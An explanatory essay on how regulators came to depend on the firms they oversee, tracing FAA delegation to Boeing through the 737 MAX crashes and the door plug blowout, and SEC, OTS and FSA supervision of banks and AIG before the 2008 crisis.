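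FAA staff gradually stopped understanding what they were approving. On the 747-400, they did not understand the flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems, so they delegated approval of the entire system to Boeing's designees. They also delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that they had kept on earlier projects. *Aircraft Certification* (GAO, 1993), the study behind the testimony, adds that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or the analyses of what would happen if a system failed.

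Training and turnover made this worse. Of the 12 FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one had attended a software course in three years. In the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software systems, the share of engineers with at least six years' experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. The FAA had identified a need for 23 in-house experts but had filled only 8 posts, and nobody had to consult them. One expert learned from an industry contact that Boeing's 777 design left out devices that stop cracks from spreading through the fuselage. The certification engineer had not asked for his help because she believed there was no problem.

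Delegation had kept the FAA's coverage ratio up, because somebody reviewed nearly everything. But engineers learn a technology partly by reviewing it, so an agency that delegates the review of systems it doesn't understand will understand the next generation even less. In 1989, an internal FAA review concluded that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage. Over the next three and a half years, the FAA added about 90 designees a year and 3 certification staff.

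Mead credited manufacturers with the safety record of their aircraft, but questioned how much the FAA was adding to it. Of the 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 that destroyed an airliner and had an official cause, flight crew errors accounted for 84, and failures of design, systems or structure for 16. His main counterexample was a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991 after an engine's thrust reverser, a brake for use on the runway, deployed in flight. The crash killed 223 people, and investigators found that nobody had verified by flight or wind tunnel tests what a deployment at high speed would do.

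### From the FAA's designees to Boeing's

Until 2005, the FAA appointed designees at manufacturers individually, and each had a contact at the agency who oversaw their work. That year it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes companies, and experienced ones such as Boeing select and manage the people who act for the government, with little FAA involvement.

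One of the FAA's aims was to spend less time answering designees' questions. The change achieved this by putting Boeing's managers and advisers between the designees and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Designees had to try to resolve questions inside Boeing first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and had to send Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation.

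Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, only 6 of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's airliner programmes, and some of these staff were new to the job.

| | Designees | FAA technical staff | Designees per FAA employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, all airliner makers | 299 | 89 | 3 |
| 1992, all airliner makers | 1,287 | 117 | 11 |
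| 2019, Boeing only | about 1,500 | 24 | about 63 |

The jump in the last row is partly due to differences in who was counted. The earlier counts include FAA test pilots, and the 2019 figure leaves out specialists elsewhere in the agency who also worked on Boeing's projects. The direction is still clear enough, and the 24 engineers had to do certification work of their own as well as audit Boeing's.

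The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2015 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the FAA had no sound way to determine how many people it needed to oversee the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. Many of the FAA's audit findings concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors.

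In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a planned reorganization. PASS, NATCA and AFSCME's *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) warned that the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement in projects would fall from about 40% to 15%. The unions thought that audits after the fact would probably miss unsafe features, and that expecting a company with a lot of money at stake always to judge its own designs correctly went against human nature. They had jobs to protect, but their argument doesn't depend on that. The reorganization didn't begin until July 2017, so it can't explain what had already gone wrong with the MAX.

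### How MCAS grew

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and gave the 737 larger engines in a new position on the wing. This change made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) traces the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to this change and to the aim of making the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Similar handling was worth a lot of money because airlines could then move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if such training was needed.

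MCAS was software in the flight control computer. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air (a high "angle of attack"), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-forces were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

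At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, speed trim, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing designee, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed with the plan.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. At low speeds the controls need larger movements to have the same effect, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. They also dropped the g-force condition, which low-speed flight would not meet. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so without that condition a single faulty sensor could activate the system.

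The safety case for this more powerful system relied on pilots to correct any malfunction quickly. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would shift it by about 1.1 degrees before the pilot reacted (4 × 0.27), which Boeing assumed would be manageable. A full activation of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds. In Boeing's own simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure, and cited NASA research in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected something to go wrong.

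Boeing also calculated the chance of a failure generously. It rated one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", and regulators expect such failures to occur less than once in ten million flight hours. To meet that standard, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. By that reasoning, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴). The reviewers objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure is meant for choosing flight tests and is not a standard way to show that a system is safe.

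FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but few if any of those who needed to know were aware that Boeing had made it stronger and extended it to low speeds. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Much of the paperwork consisted of revisions to documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, when FAA pilots were about to begin test flights and it was too late to influence the design. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An internal Boeing document with the same date records the "catastrophic" simulator result. The FAA officials who dealt with training had heard about the original MCAS but not the stronger version.

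Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA first kept and later delegated to Boeing's designees.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew regained control after a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches. The next morning a different crew flew the aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13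 minutes after take-off the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In December its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157 people. A faulty reading triggered MCAS four times. The pilots used the cut-out switches, but they had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed rises. When they could not turn it, they restored the power, and MCAS activated again. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

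Lion Air's maintenance and record-keeping contributed to the first crash. The captains of both flights had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and nobody had told the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed, yet some commentators blamed the pilots.

### Why the FAA missed it

The FAA's office for Boeing was short of staff, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But it concluded only that staff shortages "may have contributed" to having too few specialists on the project. Extra staff would have been reading the same outdated documents, so they might have helped more by letting the office keep the MCAS analysis, instead of delegating it, and ask what had changed.

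Oversight also depended on FAA staff having enough expertise to ask the right questions. MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot, and no rule had been written with this use in mind. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had understood this, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column. The agency also had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, had warned in 2006 that safety assessments were leaving out some failures in this interaction. Mead had described similar gaps in expertise in 1993, long before Boeing took charge of its designees, so the problem predated the ODA system.

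Boeing also withheld information from the FAA. The House committee's report describes a "culture of concealment", though it acknowledges that no rule required Boeing to share the ten-second simulator result. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a federal fraud charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes either. The inspector general found in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. He also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old models, which left considerable room for honest misunderstanding.

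Some of Boeing's designees knew about the danger. In 2016 one of them raised concerns internally about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two faults that later brought the aircraft down, but did not report them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that November, 39% of the designees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere the House report describes the 39% as having experienced pressure, which is a stronger claim. Under the older system, a designee with doubts would have had a regular contact at the FAA to call.

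The committee's staff went further and concluded that Boeing had captured the regulator. They had evidence that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey of its safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Still, a lack of staff doesn't easily explain why the specialists were overruled, because in those cases the FAA had people who found the problem.

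Congress had pushed in the same direction for years. In 2003 it told the FAA to certify companies that could vouch for their own designs, and in 2012 it told the agency to streamline certification, which the FAA did partly by expanding ODA. An act signed in October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, directed the FAA to delegate fully the functions in each company's approved manual unless safety or the public interest required otherwise. The act came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows what FAA managers were hearing from Congress, which set their budget.

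Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about the stronger MCAS probably did the most direct damage. But a company can play down a new system much more easily when the regulator has handed over the relevant analysis and has few people able to spot what is odd about it. The House committee also found that Boeing never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny. Delegation is supposed to free the regulator to focus on the riskiest items, but here the FAA depended on Boeing to identify them.

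### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation start with the safety record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US airlines had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, when there were more than ten million flights a year, one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. Designees did most of the certification work throughout.

Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that fall, so the record cannot show that delegation works, but it does make it hard to argue that heavy delegation generally produces dangerous aircraft. The MAX was an exception, with two fatal crashes in roughly 500,000 flights before it was grounded. That is four per million flights, compared with a worldwide average of about 0.3 to 0.4 per million. A rate based on two crashes is very uncertain, but both had the same cause.

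Doing without designees would also be expensive. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that bringing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's system and had no reason to underestimate. Still, to match Boeing's unit alone, the FAA would have to expand an office of 45 people about 33-fold, hire many of those engineers from Boeing, and keep their knowledge current.

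Regulators can add staff time more easily than they can acquire knowledge of the product. The people who best understand a flight control system are usually those who built it, so most aviation authorities delegate work to them. Bank supervisors reasoned similarly when they let large banks measure risk with their own models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged. Most of its members came from authorities that also delegate, so they were unlikely to condemn the practice outright. But their condition is demanding, and the FAA did not meet it.

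A regulator can also choose what to delegate. It might let designees review seats, wiring and well-understood parts, and itself review any system that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. That would take a few dozen more good engineers, rather than 10,000 people, and a rule requiring companies to disclose such systems early.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. The FAA's (2022) review of the redesigned aircraft lists the faults in MCAS, including that it relied on a single sensor, activated repeatedly and could move the stabilizer too far. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it continued to issue each aircraft's airworthiness certificate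 itself, a job it had taken back from Boeing a year earlier.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's original design complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) maintains that reliance on one sensor broke an FAA requirement. If the design complied, the rules needed fixing, but if it did not, the process for checking compliance needed fixing.

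The reform bill got more support than the House report had. Two weeks after the report came out, DeFazio and Larsen (2020) presented the bill as bipartisan in *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*. Congress passed a revised version that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law keeps ODA but gives the FAA more control over the designees. The FAA must approve each person a company selects and assign its own advisers to them. Designees may talk to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work expose the company to fines. A manufacturer must disclose systems that can command the aircraft without the pilot's input, and the FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

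Those provisions closely match the failures over MCAS. The same act also barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX lacked one and were behind schedule, but that month Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

### The door plug and what followed

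Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived. The NTSB found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and then closed it without the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the work.

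Most of the 2020 law concerned design, but the door plug failure arose in production, where the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own quality system. In 2015, the agency had settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing, over problems that included badly made fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, compared with a gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018. In 2025, the NTSB mainly blamed the door plug failure on Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, but it also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated lapses in recording the removal of parts.

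This time the FAA imposed a penalty that mattered to Boeing. It grounded 171 aircraft, sent more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Unlike a fine, the cap limits the number of aircraft the FAA has to oversee, and Boeing can get it lifted only by satisfying the regulator. In June 2024 the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident, relying too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting the factory floor. In 2017 the unions had made much the same complaint about design approval.

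In February 2024, an expert panel created under the 2020 law reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit to make retaliation against designees harder, but that retaliation was still possible. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the door plug failure. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to sign off on an aircraft the designee had found noncompliant to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, more than two years after the law prohibited such pressure.

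Even so, the FAA began to return some authority that month. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch aircraft being built, when they could see problems such as missing bolts before a panel covered them. Alternating weeks also lets the agency compare the condition of aircraft that arrive for certification in its own weeks and in Boeing's.

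In October 2025 the FAA raised the production cap to 42 a month. At that rate Boeing would build about 500 MAX aircraft a year, 10% more than under the old cap, and FAA inspectors would need to cover all of them. Earlier that year, in February, the government had dismissed about 400 FAA employees who were still on probation. The transportation secretary said that none held critical safety jobs, while the union PASS said that they had supported safety work. Since 2022 the FAA has renewed Boeing's ODA for three years at a time instead of the usual five, and the current term runs until mid-2028.

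## Financial supervision before 2008

A bank supervisor's main job is to make sure that a bank can survive its losses. Before 2008, many large banks calculated for themselves how much capital they needed to absorb losses, much as Boeing's own engineers judged whether its designs were safe. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and that the bank does not have to repay. Leverage is assets divided by capital. The investment bank Bear Stearns had leverage of about 33 before it collapsed in March 2008, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

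The SEC supervised Bear Stearns and four other investment banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a US agency for savings banks, supervised the insurance group AIG, and Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). By the end of 2008, each of these firms had failed, sold itself or taken government support. Investigators later found thinly staffed offices, but also supervisors who had noticed dangers and had not acted on them.

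### Capital by the bank's own estimate

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standards for bank capital. Its 1988 accord, Basel I, sorted assets into a few classes. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage counted at half, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of the total. A bank with £100 billion of mortgages therefore needed £4 billion of capital (£100 billion × 50% × 8%). The calculation was easy to check, but the classes were crude. A loan to a failing company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one, so banks had a reason to prefer riskier borrowers who paid higher interest.

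Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks replace the fixed weights with estimates from their own records. A bank estimated how likely its borrowers were to default and how much it would lose if they did, and a formula turned the estimates into a weight. If the weight on those mortgages fell from 50% to 15%, the bank needed only £1.2 billion of capital. Banks had used their own models for traded assets since the late 1990s. These models calculate "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. They don't measure how large the loss could be on the hundredth day, and because they usually rely on recent prices, they tend to show little risk after a long calm.

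Supervisors had to approve banks' risk models and could demand extra capital. But to challenge an estimate, they needed the bank's data, an understanding of how its traders hedged, and staff who could have built the model themselves. People with those skills could earn far more at a bank. Banks also benefited financially from errors that understated risk, because these freed capital for new business or dividends. Such errors could be hard to detect, since a mortgage model may look accurate until house prices fall, whereas a flight test can quickly expose an aircraft manufacturer's mistake.

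Basel II came too late to explain most of the losses at ordinary commercial banks. RBS switched to it only in January 2008, and American commercial banks were still preparing to adopt it. More of the damage came from the older trading models and from the Basel II standards that the five American investment banks had adopted early.

Fixed rules were vulnerable too, because some relied on credit ratings. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how the rating agency Moody's took on a much larger number of complex mortgage deals without adding enough staff to match. One former manager recalled that investment banks often hired away his best people. Moody's could have afforded more analysts with the revenue from these deals.

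### Choosing a supervisor by choosing a charter

In the United States, a financial firm's legal form determined who supervised it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised lenders with a national bank charter, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, or "thrifts", with a federal charter. If a parent company owned a commercial bank, the Federal Reserve supervised the group, but if it owned only a thrift, the OTS did. The Government Accountability Office noted in 2009 that bank parents had to meet capital requirements and thrift parents did not.

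A firm could therefore change its supervisor by changing its charter. Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the OTS. The OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so its income rose when a firm joined and fell when one left.

The investment banks had to choose a supervisor because a 2002 European Union law required foreign financial groups operating in the EU to have a home supervisor responsible for the whole group. The SEC oversaw the banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for themselves and for customers, but nobody supervised the groups as a whole. The banks could have reorganized the small deposit-taking businesses they owned to come under the Fed or the OTS. Instead they lobbied the SEC to create a supervision programme for them. The OTS protested that Congress had given this job to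 the OTS and the Fed.

The SEC had no explicit legal authority to make the banking groups accept supervision, so it made the programme voluntary. Donaldson (2010), who chaired the SEC at the time, testified that the agency used its existing authority over the broker-dealers as a basis for examining their parent companies. In return for accepting supervision, the groups could use their own risk models to calculate the broker-dealers' capital.

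The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting firms choose their supervisor had set off a race to the weakest one. That describes the thrift charter well. The investment banks' preference for the SEC is weaker evidence, since the agency already knew them and their business, although it had never supervised whole firms for financial soundness.

### Thirteen monitors for five investment banks

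The SEC admitted Merrill Lynch to the programme in 2004, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns in 2005. The fullest account of what followed is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that a senator requested after Bear's collapse.

About 13 SEC monitors followed the five firms in teams of three, so some must have served on more than one team. They read the firms' filings and met with the firms' staff, at least monthly in the case of Bear Stearns. By the end of 2007 the five firms held more than $4 trillion in assets, or over $300 billion per monitor. Seven other people were responsible for inspections, and their office had no head.

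That office took over most inspections from another part of the SEC in March 2007 and had not completed any eighteen months later. The SEC had inspected Bear when the firm applied to join, but never again examined risk management across the whole firm. Even the entry inspections were less useful than they should have been, because the SEC admitted four of the five firms before finishing them. After the handover, neither office followed up some of the earlier findings. The old office thought this was no longer its job, and the new one assumed the old office was still responsible.

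The SEC was slow elsewhere too. The division that reviews companies' annual reports took seven and a half months to ask Bear Stearns about its exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Bear replied at the end of January 2008, more than three months late. The second reviewer finished reading the reply on 2 April, after JPMorgan had agreed to buy the firm.

Yet the monitors knew that Bear's mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, specialized in exotic derivatives rather than mortgages, and had not properly reviewed the mortgage models. In 2006 they studied losses at a Bear subsidiary. The auditors' expert considered these precisely the kind of losses that became the subprime crisis within a year. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that the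 monitors had pressed Bear to hold fewer mortgages, reduce its leverage or, before March 2008, raise more capital.

The audit also shows how little a supervisor could learn from a bank's models. Bear's risk managers, who reported to the SEC, used different models from its traders, so the reported value at risk did not match the risks the traders thought they were taking. Bear used the figures more for reporting to the SEC than for managing its own risk, and its risk managers sometimes could not explain how the firm-wide figure related to those for individual trading desks.

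Bear Stearns passed the SEC's tests until it collapsed. Its capital stayed above the required 10% of risk-weighted assets, and in early March 2008 it had $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, against a requirement of $5 billion. The SEC tested whether a firm could survive a year without unsecured loans, assuming that lenders would still accept good collateral. That month, lenders refused to lend even against good collateral. Bear had seen this weakness in the test, and from November 2006 it worked on a 60-day plan that counted only on credit lines it already had, and tried to line up committed lenders. More inspectors applying the SEC's test would only have confirmed that Bear passed it. The agency needed a better test, and its monitors could have got the idea for one from Bear's own plans.

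The staffing was also partly the SEC's choice. Its budget had been tight, but the programme's roughly 25 people made up less than 1% of its workforce. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC set out to raise the number to about 40. In a separate programme for 146 other brokers that belonged to larger groups, it closely reviewed the filings of only six.

SEC staff had one good excuse: a firm could leave the programme if they demanded too much. But a firm that left would have faced restrictions in Europe, so it had a reason to stay. Basel II also calls for supervisors to ask for more than the minimum capital where a bank's risks warrant it. According to the auditors, the staff acted as if they had no mandate to do so while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

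The auditors did not claim that lax supervision caused Bear's collapse, and SEC staff argued that the whole banking industry had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, as saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he closed the programme that September. By then, none of the five was still an independent investment bank outside the Fed's supervision, except for the bankrupt remains of Lehman.

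### Did the SEC let the banks borrow more?

A common account of the crisis is that the SEC abolished a limit on the investment banks' leverage in 2004. Marginal Revolution's *Andrew Lo reviews 21 books on the financial crisis* (2011) calls it a myth that the limit rose from 12 to 1 to 33 to 1. Coffee (2009), a law professor, told the Senate that the programme had let the banks determine their own "permissible leverage". The economist Andrew Lo disagreed. In *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), he traced the story to Lee Pickard, who had run the relevant SEC division in the 1970s, and cited it as an example of an error that scholars had repeated as fact.

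Lo is right that the 2004 rule did not loosen the SEC's limit on leverage. That limit applied to the broker-dealer, whereas the figure of 33 to 1 measures the leverage of the whole group. A broker-dealer could either keep its debts below 15 times its "net capital" (it had to warn the SEC at 12 times) or hold net capital equal to 2% of certain sums, mainly what customers owed it. The big firms used the second test, so the 15 to 1 limit had not been constraining them.

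The SEC's 2004 rule changed how firms calculated net capital. Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, explains that a broker-dealer starts with its net worth and subtracts a deduction for the risk of each asset. The rule let firms set these deductions with their own models, and the SEC expected the deductions to fall by about 40% on average. Suppose a broker-dealer had a net worth of $10 billion and deductions of $5 billion, giving it net capital of $5 billion. If its deductions fell by 40%, to $3 billion, it would have net capital of $7 billion with the same assets. It could pass the extra $2 billion to its parent, and the group could use the money to support more borrowing elsewhere without raising any from shareholders.

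It is unclear how much the banks used this freedom. Lo pointed out that their leverage had been as high in 1998 as it was in 2007. Kwak replied that leverage rose at every bank in the group after 2004, and that matching the 1998 level is not reassuring, because the near-collapse of a hedge fund threatened the financial system that year. He did not claim to know how much of the rise the rule had caused. Both sides relied on people with reputations at stake. Pickard had helped to write the old rule, and Erik Sirri, the official whose denial Lo quoted, had run the division in charge of the investment bank programme.

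The SEC made it easier for the banks to do more with the same capital, but it did not abolish a leverage limit on them. A bigger failing was probably taking responsibility for whole groups without setting a leverage limit for them, although US banking regulators had one for banks.

### The OTS and AIG

The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised AIG, an insurance group with more than $1 trillion in assets, because AIG owned a savings bank. The agency's testimony put the bank's assets at $1.1 billion (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010), about a thousandth of what the group had held. General Motors and General Electric also owned thrifts under the agency, and ProPublica reports that financial firms preferred it as their supervisor.

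AIG's trouble came mainly from its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond defaults. AIG also had to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of money long before the bonds defaulted. Insurance Journal (2011), summarizing the crisis inquiry, reports that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps, even though they resembled insurance.

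But the OTS had claimed responsibility for the group. To satisfy the same European law that had brought the investment banks under SEC supervision, it spent years persuading the European Union to accept it as AIG's supervisor, and promised continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG's rescue, contrasts these commitments with what officials said afterwards. The agency's regional director thought its authority over the group existed to protect the savings bank. John Reich, a former OTS head, told the inquiry that he had not understood what the European role required and that, as late as September 2008, he had "no clue" how much AIG owed on its swaps.

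AIG had published the total value of its swaps in its annual reports, but the examiner in charge of AIG until late 2006 said that the OTS had not known about the swaps during his tenure. The agency did a limited review in July 2007, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer look until 2008. A week later, Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for cash. By September 2008 AIG could not meet such demands, and the Fed lent it $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

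Consumer Watchdog quotes Scott Polakoff, acting head of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2009, as saying that the agency should have taken "an entirely different approach" in 2004. AIG was still selling the riskiest swaps that year and stopped in 2005. By the time the OTS looked at them, AIG could reduce the danger only by hedging, selling assets or raising capital, all of which became more expensive as the market fell.

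Reich later compared an agency like his overseeing all of AIG to a gnat on an elephant. He was surely right about size, and the OTS also lacked the expertise to see how demands for cash could sink the company. But the OTS had campaigned for the job, and one curious accountant could have found the swaps in AIG's annual report.

### Northern Rock and RBS

In Britain, firms could not choose their regulator in the same way, because the FSA supervised banks, insurers and securities firms. It still missed the weakness of a fairly simple mortgage bank.

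Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other financial firms instead of relying on savers' deposits, as a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* describes. When it could no longer borrow this way in August 2007, it had to turn to the Bank of England for emergency support. News of that support in September set off the first run on a British bank in over a century.

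An FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock in February 2006. It decided that the bank deserved the lightest form of supervision and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The next major review would have been due in early 2009, about 17 months after the run on the bank.

In June 2007 the FSA also approved Northern Rock's own models for calculating capital under Basel II. The bank expected to need less capital as a result, and the next month it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. The models estimated the chance that its borrowers would stop paying, but the bank failed because it lost its funding, which the capital calculation did not cover.

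The FSA's internal auditors examined how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) says they found, among other failings, that too few people directly supervised the bank, but also that supervisors did not follow up with its managers on how vulnerable it was to changing markets and lacked oversight from their own bosses. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that staff had kept no record of key meetings. Pollock (2008) reports in *FSA's many failings* that gaps in the files before the 2006 review prevented even the auditors from fully establishing what had happened.

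In response, the FSA planned to add 100 supervisory staff, for a total of more than 600 (Walsh, 2008). This increase of about a fifth came with a new group of specialists for the banks whose failure would do the most harm. The FSA kept its philosophy, and its announcement, carried by Mondo Visione, reaffirmed that it would regulate through broad principles and that a firm's board and managers were primarily responsible for its soundness.

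Seven months later, in October 2008, the government had to rescue RBS, a far larger bank. RBS had too little capital and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. In 2007 it had also led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, after an inspection of ABN that produced two lever arch folders and a CD. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) blamed poor decisions by the bank's managers and also criticized the FSA's own supervision. MoneyWeek's *FSA sees mix of factors behind the failure of RBS* quotes the report's judgement that the FSA had been "too focused on conduct regulation" (how firms treat their customers) and had not adequately supervised the soundness of major banks.

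Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, acknowledged that the regulator had devoted too few resources to the banks that mattered most to the financial system, according to City AM's *FSA says RBS report will show regulatory deficiency*. The FSA had more than 2,000 employees and could have assigned more of them to RBS, but it didn't because its leaders thought large banks were safe and because politicians of both main parties wanted light regulation.

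### Capacity or will

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". In its view, the SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital, and bank regulators could have restrained Citigroup, which needed several rounds of government support. Its main example was mortgage lending, where the Fed had had the authority since 1994 to ban abusive mortgages, including those from lenders it did not supervise. A few lawyers and economists could have written a rule against lending to people without checking whether they could repay, but the Fed did not adopt one until July 2008. Enforcing the rule would have taken more people, though many lenders would have complied without being examined.

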